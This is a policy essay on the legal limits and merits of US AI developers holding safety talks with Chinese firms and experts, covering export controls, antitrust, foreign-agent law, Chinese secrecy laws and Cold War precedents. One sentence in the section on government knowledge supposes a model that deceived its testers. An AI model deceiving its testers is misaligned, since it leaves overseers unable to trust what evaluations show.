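The Logan Act rests on the idea that the country should have one voice abroad. The best-known statement of this idea comes from the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp* (1936), in which prosecutors charged an arms company with conspiring to sell fifteen machine guns to Bolivia, which was at war. Congress had let the president ban such sales, and the company argued that Congress could not delegate so much power. The Court upheld the ban. Justice George Sutherland added that the president is the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations and that in making treaties "he alone negotiates".

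Sutherland's remarks went well beyond what the case required, and the U.S. Supreme Court later narrowed them in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). The parents of a boy born in Jerusalem relied on a statute that entitled him to have Israel listed on his passport as his place of birth. The president's policy was to recognise no country's sovereignty over the city. The Court held that only the president may recognise foreign governments and their borders, so Congress could not force him to contradict that policy. But the government had also asked for exclusive authority over diplomatic relations and most other foreign affairs powers, and the Court refused to acknowledge such "unbounded power". It insisted that Congress makes the law in foreign as well as domestic affairs.

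Scholars disagree about how much this changed. *Zivotofsky v. Kerry and the Balance of Power* argues that the decision as a whole suggests the old remarks still have influence.

In February 2026 the Court set another limit, holding by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute, does not let the president impose tariffs (Hickey, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*, 2026). Chief Justice John Roberts also wrote that a connection with foreign affairs does not exempt the president from the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress for very large claims of power. The three Democratic appointees did not join that part, so it lacked a majority (SCOTUSblog, *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*, 2026). Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in dissent, thought the doctrine should not apply in foreign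 affairs (E&E News, *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*).

These cases divide power among the president, Congress and the courts. They support the view that a company can't speak for the United States, which hardly anyone disputes, but they don't show that it is barred from speaking for itself. To stop a meeting, the president would need a statute, and the 1977 Act is a poor candidate because the powers it grants don't cover personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

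### Export controls

Export controls apply to technology and software, so they matter most at the third step of the scale, where the parties exchange methods. The Commerce Department administers them under the Export Administration Regulations. An engineer can "export" technology by explaining it in a conversation or letting a foreign visitor read source code, even inside the United States.

US export regulations exempt published information, so an engineer may talk to anyone about a paper, dataset or test that the public can download. The regulations also exempt fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as long as the researchers have not accepted secrecy restrictions. An American may send an unpublished manuscript to a foreign co-author if they intend to publish it.

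A company may need a licence to share unpublished technology, depending on what it is and who receives it. Much of what a developer knows about testing models is too ordinary to be on the Commerce Department's control list, and an engineer can usually tell a Chinese university about it without a licence. But foreign organisations on the Entity List can receive controlled goods, software and technology only under licence. For most of them, this requirement covers everything subject to the export regulations, including technology that anyone else in China could receive without a licence.

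Zhipu is the best test of what this means for safety talks. In January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed the Seoul pledges, the Commerce Department added the company and several subsidiaries to the Entity List, saying their AI research advanced China's military modernisation. The department also set a presumption that it would refuse licences to export to them.

An American developer can still meet Zhipu. It can explain its published safety policy, describe in general terms why it fears a certain capability, and ask how Zhipu keeps its Seoul promises. It can listen to almost anything Zhipu says, since information from Zhipu is not an American export. But it needs a licence to give Zhipu its private test code, or to explain an unpublished technique for training a model to refuse dangerous requests. The regulations don't cover a promise to delay a model, because such a promise transfers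 no technology.

Published work is exempt, so the developer could avoid needing a licence by publishing the test first. This works for a general test of whether a model deceives its users. It is a bad idea for a detailed test of biological weapons knowledge, because publication would give the details to everyone, including the people the test is meant to stop. The developer may not share classified information, whatever the recipient's status.

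The Entity List covers more than companies. In March 2025 the Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory that had helped host the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety a year earlier. A researcher can also have more than one employer. Zhipu grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua, and an American who shares unpublished code with a professor there needs to know whether it will end up at the company.

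In September 2025 the department also extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended that rule on 10 November as part of a truce with China, and the suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless the department renewed it. The department can change the list and the regulations without a vote in Congress, as its recent rule on remote access to chips shows, so a company needs to check both shortly before a meeting.

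Giving someone access can be unwise even when it is lawful. Semafor's *Debatable* cites a New York Times report that Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos. A company can refuse access for security reasons even if no export rule requires it to.

### The exemption for technical standards

The Commerce Department has already had to deal with American companies that were afraid to speak in front of a Chinese company under export restrictions. In May 2019 it put Huawei, the telecommunications company, on the Entity List. Huawei's engineers sat on many of the committees that write technical standards for mobile networks. American companies didn't know whether a remark at a committee meeting might count as an unlicensed export, so some of their engineers held back, while Huawei could keep making proposals.

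The department corrected this in June 2020 by letting American companies release some less sensitive technology to Huawei without a licence if the purpose was to develop or revise a standard. In September 2022 it extended the permission to all organisations on the Entity List and to some software.

The 2022 version defines a standard as a document, meant for common and repeated use, that sets voluntary rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or processes. The participants must also intend to publish the result. If an American engineer and one from Zhipu drafted a public method for testing AI systems, for example in a committee of the International Organization for Standardization, they would have a strong claim to the exemption. A common format for incident reports might qualify too.

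A Geneva-style meeting mostly wouldn't qualify for the standards exemption, because its participants exchange views in private and aren't writing a standard. Calling it a standards workshop wouldn't help if nobody meant to publish a standard. The exemption also doesn't cover highly controlled technology. It is still a useful precedent, because the Commerce Department accepted that the United States can lose influence when participants stay silent in front of a listed company. The same argument applies to safety, though the department has more reason to be cautious about tests that reveal weapons knowledge than about the workings of a mobile network.

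### Agreeing with a competitor to slow down

Competition law applies when companies bargain. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without considering their justifications. Two developers that agreed to delay their next models would be limiting what their customers could buy. Because such a deal would be unusual, a court might look at its effects before deciding, but it could still find the deal illegal.

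AI developers' natural defence to an antitrust claim would be that racing is dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would put the public at risk. The Court held that a defendant can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful, because Congress has already decided in favour of competition. AI developers could reply that they fear an uncontrollable system rather than shoddy work at a low price. That danger is more serious, but they would still be arguing that competition causes harm.

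A deal with a Chinese competitor falls under American law if it has a direct, substantial and foreseeable effect on American commerce. Chinese companies may be better protected than their American partners. When American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices, the makers said the Chinese government had required it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that American judges need not treat a foreign government's account of its own law as conclusive. An appeals court still ordered the case dismissed in 2021, deferring to China because its law conflicted with American law. An American developer that joined a slowdown on its own initiative would have no order from its government to cite in its defense.

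Even a public offer carries some risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, accused the marketing company Valassis of using a call with investors to invite its rival to end a price war. Valassis settled, so no court ruled on the commission's legal theory. A chief executive who announces "we will pause if they pause" makes a similar invitation, but about safety rather than price.

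Parallel promises like the Seoul pledges carry less legal risk, as does a delay that a company decides on alone. Competitors can also lobby governments together for a slowdown, even one that would bind them all, because American courts protect joint petitions to government. Companies have fairly wide freedom to agree on how to test models, as long as each decides for itself when to release its own.

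European and Chinese companies face similar rules. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean car emissions more thoroughly than the law required. Unlike that agreement, a safety pause is supposed to serve the public interest, but the case shows that competitors can break the law by restricting technical development, even without fixing prices. China's Anti-Monopoly Law expressly forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology or products. It allows exemptions for some public purposes, and Beijing could presumably find one easily for a slowdown it wanted.

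### Carrying messages for the other side

The foreign relations chapter of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, which contains the Logan Act, also makes it a crime to agree to act in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the attorney general. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 covers more people. It can require someone to register if they try to influence American policy or public opinion at the request of a foreign organisation, including a government, university or non-profit group.

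A company that meets Chinese experts and then tells Congress its own views is acting for itself and doesn't have to register. The risk begins if the Chinese side asks it to take a proposal to Washington. If a Tsinghua institute gives an American executive a draft agreement on testing and asks for help winning over the White House, passing the draft to an official as information is less risky than campaigning for it at the institute's request, which starts to look like agency. The 1938 Act exempts purely scientific and academic work, but that exemption offers little protection to someone lobbying for a policy.

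Criminal cases over this sort of conduct have become less likely since February 2025, when the Justice Department told its prosecutors to reserve criminal charges under both laws for conduct resembling traditional espionage by foreign governments. A later attorney general could reverse that instruction, so a company would be wise to keep a record of who asked for what.

### What the Chinese participants may say

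China's Foreign Relations Law of 2023 likewise puts foreign affairs under the centralised leadership of the Communist Party. It also obliges companies, institutions and citizens to protect the country's interests in international exchanges, a duty vague enough to cover much ordinary conversation. A Chinese engineer who offered a foreign competitor a slowdown without approval would be taking a personal risk, even if no official could name the exact rule the engineer had broken.

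The best-known Chinese duty is in Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with law. Western officials often take this to mean that any Chinese company must hand over whatever the security services want. Some lawyers read it more narrowly, as a general duty that depends on other laws for its procedures and limits. The difference matters less than it may seem for someone planning a safety meeting, because a Chinese company would find it very hard to challenge a request in court. American agencies can also compel companies to produce information, but companies can and do challenge those demands before independent judges.

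Secrecy rules also limit what people in China can share with foreigners. China revised its state secrets law in 2024 to add a duty to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do some harm if leaked. The Criminal Law punishes people who illegally give state secrets or intelligence to foreign organisations, and the courts have read "intelligence" to include unpublished matters that affect national security. These rules could easily cover a serious AI incident at a state laboratory. The researcher who knows most about the incident may therefore be less free than others to warn an American colleague. Officials can authorise such a disclosure through an official incident channel, but participants in a private meeting can't.

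China's Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, also creates a risk for foreign visitors. It covers documents and data that concern national security, even if they aren't state secrets. An American who presses a Chinese engineer for unpublished test results may only want to learn about safety, but a Chinese investigator could suspect espionage.

Two laboratories could compare ordinary test scores under China's data rules. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to get official clearance before sending "important data" abroad. But rules issued in March 2024 exempt academic cooperation if the data contains no personal information or important data, and they let companies assume that data is not "important" unless the authorities have told them or publicly announced that it is. China also controls technology exports. Its list of restricted technologies has included some kinds of AI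 since 2020, so a Chinese developer may need a licence to share unpublished methods, just as an American one may.

The legal restrictions also depend on where the meeting is held. A foreign non-profit that organises an event in mainland China must register with the police or work through a Chinese partner that files for permission. Meeting in Geneva avoids this, but the Chinese guests then have to travel. People who handle state secrets need approval to leave the country, and the authorities reportedly go further than the written rules. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that the travellers would reveal confidential information, or that the US government would detain an executive as a bargaining chip.

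Some people from China can still visit American AI companies, as Concordia AI did with OpenAI in autumn 2026. But the travel limits most affect the people who build China's leading models, so American companies are more likely to meet academics and non-profit staff.

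## The case for companies holding their own safety talks

American developers can legally discuss most safety questions with Chinese experts. The case for doing so has four premises: developers know things about their models that governments don't, they control much of the conduct at issue, private talks can continue when official ones lapse, and technical exchange builds the shared terms and trust that later agreements need. The premises don't all support the same kind of talks, and the last is the hardest to test.

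### What the government doesn't know

No federal law requires a developer to tell the US government about a safety incident or a dangerous capability, according to Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin, two researchers writing in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Some states have passed such laws, but the federal bills have stalled. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to share safety data with the federal government. Trump repealed it within hours of taking office, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported. His administration's voluntary accord with leading developers, signed in September 2026, commits them to finding and fixing safety problems. Lee and Hedlin point out that the accord doesn't oblige them to tell a regulator about those problems or set reporting deadlines.

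The government can also test models itself, through the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department that began as the AI Safety Institute. The centre appears to have received $10 million in fiscal 2026. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that amount for 2026 and each of the two years before, and the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) also gives $10 million. Lee and Hedlin give $15 million a year without citing a source. Jay Obernolte, the congressman behind a bill that would give the centre $20 million a year, thinks it needs closer to $100 million.

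The Associated Press estimates that Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISSI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the ratio at almost six, which would fit the $15 million figure, and says the British institute has more than three times the staff. CAISSI has also had trouble keeping leaders. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and his replacement resigned within months. Transformer rates the centre's technical staff among the best in Washington, but neither the developers nor the rest of the government has a legal duty to listen to them.

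Washington can still learn a lot when it wants to. CAISSI helps test models before release, and in October the White House was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials closer to the president's advisers, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* calls the review of new models "nominally" voluntary, which suggests that a developer would find it hard to refuse.

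A more serious difficulty is that US officials' ignorance is mainly a reason for companies to inform them. An engineer who knows why a model deceived its testers can explain it to CAISI, and officials can then raise it with Beijing. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) similarly recommends that the US government work closely with developers on its talks with China, partly to avoid revealing trade secrets by accident, while remembering that companies have their own interests.

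Briefing officials works well for facts that fit in a memo, but less well for technical discussion, where the useful questions come up as people talk and someone has to answer them. China has a knowledge gap too. Lee and Hedlin write that some Chinese agencies lack technical capacity, and that many of the country's best specialists work in private institutes with no power to demand access to companies' most advanced models. Two official delegations could therefore discuss loss of control with no one present who had seen it happen.

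Governments could close the knowledge gap by bringing company engineers to official meetings. The gap is therefore a better argument for including companies in talks than for companies holding talks alone.

### What a company can do without a treaty

A developer decides how to test a model, how to protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and whether to delay its release. It can take more care with each of these without a treaty, and it can discuss them with a foreign developer that faces the same decisions.

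Companies already have safety measures to compare. Zhipu and Concordia AI are preparing a framework that would sort models into three zones, according to Lee and Hedlin. A developer could publish a green model in full, but would release a yellow one in stages, with access for vetted researchers, and hold back a red one until a review was complete. Bucknall and colleagues also note that 17 companies were in the first batch to sign voluntary safety commitments published by a think tank under China's industry ministry. An American developer could discuss these documents with the people who wrote them, learn how Zhipu would decide that a model is red, and tighten its own rules if the Chinese ones were better.

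Companies could also hold talks on labelling AI-generated content. Siddiqui and colleagues found that companies and governments in both countries want to be able to trace this content. They suggest that the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that works on labelling, either admit Chinese companies or open a separate dialogue with them.

But companies have less control over their models than this argument suggests. Transformer reports that in 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6 before approving it. Beijing has sent officials into Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. If a developer promised a foreign counterpart access to a model, its own government might prevent it from keeping that promise.

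These interventions mostly stop companies from doing things. A company can nearly always be more cautious than its government requires, by running another test or waiting another month, and most safety promises require no more than that. The harder problem is lost business. A developer that protects its weights better is safer even if nobody else does the same, but one that delays a model for a year may lose its customers to a competitor that doesn't. A company can therefore improve its security on its own, but for a long delay it also needs some assurance about what others will do, and talks to get that assurance begin to turn into bargaining.

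### Keeping a line open

When the official AI talks lapsed after 2024, scientists kept meeting through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. American and Soviet scientists also met during the Cold War, beginning with the first Pugwash conference on science and world affairs in 1957. According to *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989), their discussions sometimes served as a back channel between the governments.

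Frank von Hippel, an American physicist, took part in a later round of these contacts. After Ronald Reagan announced a missile defence programme in 1983, when relations were very bad, the Federation of American Scientists began exchanging visits with a committee of Soviet scientists. *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019) recounts that the Americans hoped their counterparts had influence but didn't know. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, and two of the Soviet scientists turned out to be advising him. The Americans had never heard of Gorbachev when the visits began, so they could not have planned for this, but they benefited from already knowing his advisers.

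A change of government doesn't always break official contact, though. Siddiqui and colleagues found considerable continuity between Biden's policy and Trump's, including a limited willingness to negotiate with Beijing. Private contact also depends on governments, which can refuse visas or discourage travel, as Beijing reportedly has.

Companies have their own reasons to break off talks, such as a new chief executive or a product launch, so a university or non-profit may be more reliable. The history supports having some private contacts that don't depend on who is in office, and it could be useful to include companies among them. But it doesn't show that a company should be the one to maintain contact.

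### Shared terms and low-risk topics

American and Chinese experts can agree on a phrase and mean different things by it. Siddiqui and colleagues read 44 policy and company documents from the two countries in the original languages, and found that both sides want to test models for dangerous capabilities. But a leading Chinese benchmark listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same category as gambling and pornography, while under Biden's executive order the question was whether AI makes it easier to develop a weapon than the internet already does. Two delegations could sign a promise to "test for chemical risks" and then run tests with almost nothing in common. If the people who write the tests met for an afternoon, they would probably discover the misunderstanding.

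The two countries' documents agreed most closely on unreliable systems, users' lack of information about the systems they deal with, and using AI to improve safety. They agreed only partly on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and testing, and hardly at all on privacy or legal liability. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that governments discuss capabilities that bear on national security and how to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. They suggest that standards bodies could handle ordinary product safety, such as reliability, and that Track 2 meetings could take up newer ideas, such as registering models above a certain amount of computing power.

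Bucknall and colleagues asked how much harm cooperation on a topic could do. They considered four dangers: joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than the home country, expose sensitive information, or let a hostile partner do damage, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. Their assessment of four areas of technical work was roughly as follows.

| Area | Example of joint work | Main danger | Suitability for rivals |
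|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security, or a hidden flaw lets a partner fake compliance | Better |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A state or company bends the standard to its own advantage | Better |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner misuses or tampers with it | Worse |
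| Evaluations | Joint tests of what a model can do | Methods for drawing out a model's full ability also help to improve it | Worse, except on harmless subjects such as biased output |

Verification is fairly safe because it can confirm a claim the developer has already made without showing anyone how to build a better model. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries photographed each other's territory from the air with sensors of an agreed resolution. Partners could lower the risk of a hidden flaw in the verification tools by developing them in public and paying outsiders to find weaknesses. Protocols are safer still because participants write down what they all already know.

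The safest topics aren't necessarily the most useful. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that common ground doesn't show where dialogue would be most valuable, and much of their American evidence comes from Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force. If companies leave weapons-related capabilities to governments, they may discuss watermarks instead of the serious risks. Incident reporting is an exception, because the official channel still needs a definition of an incident and developers have records they could use to draft one. They could write it in general terms, without handing over the records.

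Shared terms also don't guarantee trust or action. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects several joint statements, including a 2023 appeal by American, Chinese and other scientists for leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. The appeal has not led to an agreement between the two governments. Experts can also reach similar findings without meeting. Singer notes that the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark of Anthropic called the lab's results similar to his company's. Reading each other's papers may have contributed as much to that similarity as any conversation.

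### Seismic stations in Kazakhstan

The best historical test of the argument came when a private American group built something technical with a state-backed body in a rival country. The United States and the Soviet Union had failed to ban underground nuclear tests in 1962, partly because they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. On 6 August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing on his own initiative. The Reagan administration declined to join him and suggested that the Soviets might be cheating with small explosions.

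Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, wanted a credible outsider to check that the Soviet Union was keeping to its moratorium on nuclear tests. Three candidates came to Moscow in May 1986. Von Hippel and Kurokawa recount that a group of parliamentarians couldn't take part unless Washington joined the moratorium, and that the US administration barred the US Geological Survey from participating. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group.

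On 28 May 1986 NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says the purpose was to show that "verification is not an obstacle" to a moratorium or ban, and puts the first year's cost at $2.4 million. American researchers set up the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. The Los Angeles Times (1986) quoted a Soviet spokesman as saying that no foreigners had ever been allowed within 100 kilometres of the site.

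The academy had a mandate from Moscow, although NRDC had none from Washington. On the day the Americans set up the first station, the Soviet Communist Party's leadership endorsed the project in *CPSU CC Resolution P20/42* (1986) and ordered its propaganda department to promote it. Velikhov later told von Hippel that Gorbachev had second thoughts after hardliners objected, and that he replied to Gorbachev, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." But in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997* (1997), Velikhov said he had permission beforehand.

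Washington's reaction was mixed. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, publicly criticised the project. The administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the Nevada sites only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of its preferred device for measuring large explosions. This was its chief demand in talks on testing, so it was using the visas as leverage. The Soviets didn't accept. But NRDC reported quiet help from inside the government. The NRDC chairman's connections sped up permission to ship the seismometers and to build on federal land, according to von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*. The Soviet seismologists came to Nevada about two years later.

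The first recordings showed earthquakes and no nuclear tests. The scientists then set off chemical explosions near the test sites to measure how well the rock carried high-frequency waves, which help distinguish a small nuclear test from an earthquake. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success*, they could measure the waves at least 400 miles away in Kazakhstan but only about 250 miles away in Nevada, where the rock is more fractured. The Soviet Union would therefore have had the harder job of monitoring a ban. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, write that the project proved that such stations could detect underground explosions, locate them and estimate their size. They add that earlier accusations of Soviet tests exceeding the agreed limit turned out to be wrong.

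The political effects are harder to establish. In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest tests for a year, its first vote for a binding moratorium. NRDC said some moderate members had taken the project as a sign that Soviet attitudes to inspection were changing. But the measure was dropped in talks with the Senate, the Reagan administration did not change its mind, and Soviet testing resumed after February 1987. Congress did not force a moratorium until October 1992. A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed in 1996, though it still hasn't entered into force.

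Von Hippel and colleagues link the stations to the moratorium and the treaty. They took part in the project, and Amramina and Pilipenko have ties to the institute that supplied the Soviet seismologists, so the people who give the project the most credit are not independent historians. The Soviet Union had also collapsed by 1992, which would have weakened the case for testing even without the stations. A cautious historian could credit the stations with answering a technical objection to a ban and probably with winning some votes in 1986.

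A developer would be in a different position from NRDC. NRDC wanted a test ban, so it was hardly neutral, but it neither tested bombs nor sold seismometers. It could show its recordings to anyone, including members of Congress, while a developer would want to keep its training records from competitors. Most importantly, NRDC was checking someone else's promise, but a developer is one of the parties whose promises need checking, and it has a commercial interest in the result.

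The nearest equivalent in AI would be a university or non-profit group that tested models in both countries. It would need more help from companies than NRDC did, because university seismologists already knew how to monitor explosions, while the companies that build advanced models have much of the knowledge about them.

### What is known about private talks in general

Much of the evidence about Track 2 talks comes from participants, who are more likely to write about talks that worked. Nobody can calculate a success rate from their accounts, because meetings that achieved nothing mostly go unrecorded.

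Von Hippel and colleagues' article mentions several projects by the same circle of scientists, some of which had much more effect than others. At a workshop in 1991, an American physicist suggested to a Soviet official that uranium from surplus warheads could become fuel for power stations. The resulting deal used up 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium and supplied about half the fuel for American nuclear reactors for two decades. Another member of the circle worked out how to estimate a country's past plutonium production from traces in its old reactors. A US government laboratory confirmed that the method was accurate, but no arms control agreement has used it. The circle also proposed a way to verify that warheads had been dismantled, and the US Department of Energy questioned whether it was worth doing.

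Even this mixed record comes from unusually favourable circumstances. The Soviet scientists had a reforming leader who listened to them, and they looked for American partners because they realised their ideas would have to work in Washington too (von Hippel, 2013, *Gorbachev’s unofficial arms-control advisers*). Without receptive governments, a good unofficial plan can go unimplemented, as the Israeli-Palestinian Geneva Accord did.

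A better study would list every such dialogue begun in a given period, record each one's goals in advance, and compare the results with similar disputes in which nobody held private talks. Until someone does this for AI, the history shows only that private technical talks can help when officials are willing to use the results, not that they usually do.

### How far the argument reaches

The argument is good enough to justify safety talks. Meetings take few resources, participants can stick to topics such as verification and incident definitions, and even a small chance of making a later agreement easier is worth some engineers' time. This assumes that the company doesn't give away much in the talks, which depends on who attends and what they say.

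The case for company talks also supports parallel promises about measures that a developer would find worthwhile even if no other company adopted them, such as protecting its weights or holding back a model until testing is finished. Talks can improve these promises because each company hears how others have carried out theirs. But talks can't make a promise reliable if nobody outside the company can check it.

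The argument supports negotiation much less strongly. An engineer may understand a model's behavior better than any official but not know what the United States should offer China in return for restraint. NRDC seems to have understood its limits. It described itself as an "honest broker" between the governments and said it was interested in turning the project over to Washington.

Companies could make some small bargains themselves. For example, two developers could each agree to run the other's published test and report the result. This is negotiation by the definition used here, but each company controls what it offers, and neither government gives up anything. A mutual slowdown is different, even if it covers only the companies' own models, because the delay could affect which country is ahead. None of the four premises shows that a developer has the authority to make that decision for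 everyone else.

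## The case for leaving negotiation to governments

Those who would leave negotiation to governments argue that only a state can bind all of its developers or offer a rival what it wants. They add that governments answer to citizens and have some means of verifying a deal and punishing anyone who breaks it. They also argue that developers are doubtful judges of which outcome is best, because they profit more from some outcomes than from others. Developers accept more of this argument than their critics sometimes suggest.

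### One company's promise

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its rule that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported at the time. Under the new policy, Anthropic will not pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026).

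Both changes respond to the same commercial problem. Every week a company holds a model back gives its competitors time to release a better one and win over customers, investors and researchers. A company might accept that loss if its restraint made the world much safer, but restraint achieves little if competitors release equally dangerous models anyway.

Suppose Anthropic and Zhipu agreed to delay their next models by six months. OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba would not be bound by the deal, so either partner could soon lose business to a company in its own country. Both would want a clause that let them withdraw if an outsider moved ahead. With this many developers near the frontier, an outsider probably would, and the deal would last only until the least cautious of them released a new model. A government can solve this problem domestically by imposing the same delay on every developer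 in its country.

In a June 2026 report on AI that improves itself, Anthropic wrote that a slowdown would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes this passage. Competition law makes it risky for those companies to agree privately, which is another reason to involve governments.

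Companies sometimes slow down on their own. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Anthropic's delay, announced in November, was for at least six weeks. These delays cost money and were more than gestures, but they are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes a coordinated slowdown would gain. 80,000 Hours also says that OpenAI released Astra even though testers had told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

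A more serious objection is that a state can bind only its own developers. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wants any American slowdown to be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes. This applies to countries a condition much like the one in Anthropic's new policy. A law could stop American companies from undercutting each other, but the United States would still have a reason to speed up again when China got close.

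Estimates of the American lead over China vary. Trump puts it at a year or more. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates six to seven months, and argues that the United States may not need an agreement with China at all. Chinese companies learn a lot from American models, and the article estimates that they would otherwise be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might stay roughly the same.

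The American companies would keep building during those six months, so the measure would delay releases without slowing the growth of capabilities. It would also be less effective if Chinese companies could make the same advances themselves. But if ChinaTalk is right, some useful restraint requires no negotiation with Beijing, though a government would still be needed to hold every American developer to the same wait.

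### What Beijing wants in return

On 30 August 2026 the state-linked commentary account Yuyuan Tantian set terms for the official talks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). It wanted the United States to prove, before any "substantive" discussion, that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Two weeks later the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, complained in a journal article that some countries restrict access to advanced technology in the name of national security. The Insider reports that he criticised both Biden and Trump for limiting chip exports.

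Only Washington can meet demands like these. Anthropic has proposed rules that might partly meet the August demand, but it can't make them binding on anyone else. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a June 2026 framework under which the most capable models would undergo mandatory outside testing, developers would report serious security incidents within 15 days, and a government agency could block a dangerous model.

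A developer has a few things to trade, such as a delay to its own model or access to it. Anthropic's most valuable offer to Beijing might be to stop lobbying for chip controls. But if a company changed its policy advice as part of a deal, officials in Washington would have a strong reason to ignore that advice in future.

Governments can offer more than companies can, but tying safety to trade could damage both. The Korea Times column *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* argues against exchanging tariff truces and chip access for promises about AI risk. A trade dispute could stall safety work, and a government that expects concessions for safety measures has a reason to withhold ones it would have taken anyway. The United States might also hand over chips it couldn't take back in exchange for a promise it couldn't check. The 2024 talks, in which the Chinese side brought up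 export controls, never reached a second round.

Amodei also wants to keep chips out of any bargain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says the United States should pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, go further and recommend extending the American lead, partly to gain leverage in international negotiations. Neither approach gives China much reason to agree beyond American restraint and a shared interest in avoiding disaster. Those reasons may be enough for incident warnings or a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, because both countries benefit immediately. It is harder to see why China would accept a limit on pace that kept it behind.

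One possible answer comes from a model of an AI race by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in the New Indian Express, summarises the model. Two players compete, and their choices depend on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the damage from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Under some conditions both pause, and under others both race. In a third case, both want to pause but each fears the other will cheat. In the fourth, the leader pauses and the other player races to catch up.

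According to this summary, the sprint ends when the laggard expects more harm from catastrophe, and restricting its chips doesn't have that effect. Good evidence of danger might therefore change Beijing's behaviour more than a trade concession would. Companies have much of that evidence and can share some of it without asking for anything in return. But a two-player model leaves out competition among companies within each country, the problem Anthropic's pledge ran into. Beijing also wants chips for reasons unrelated to safety.

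### Who can check a deal, and who can refuse one

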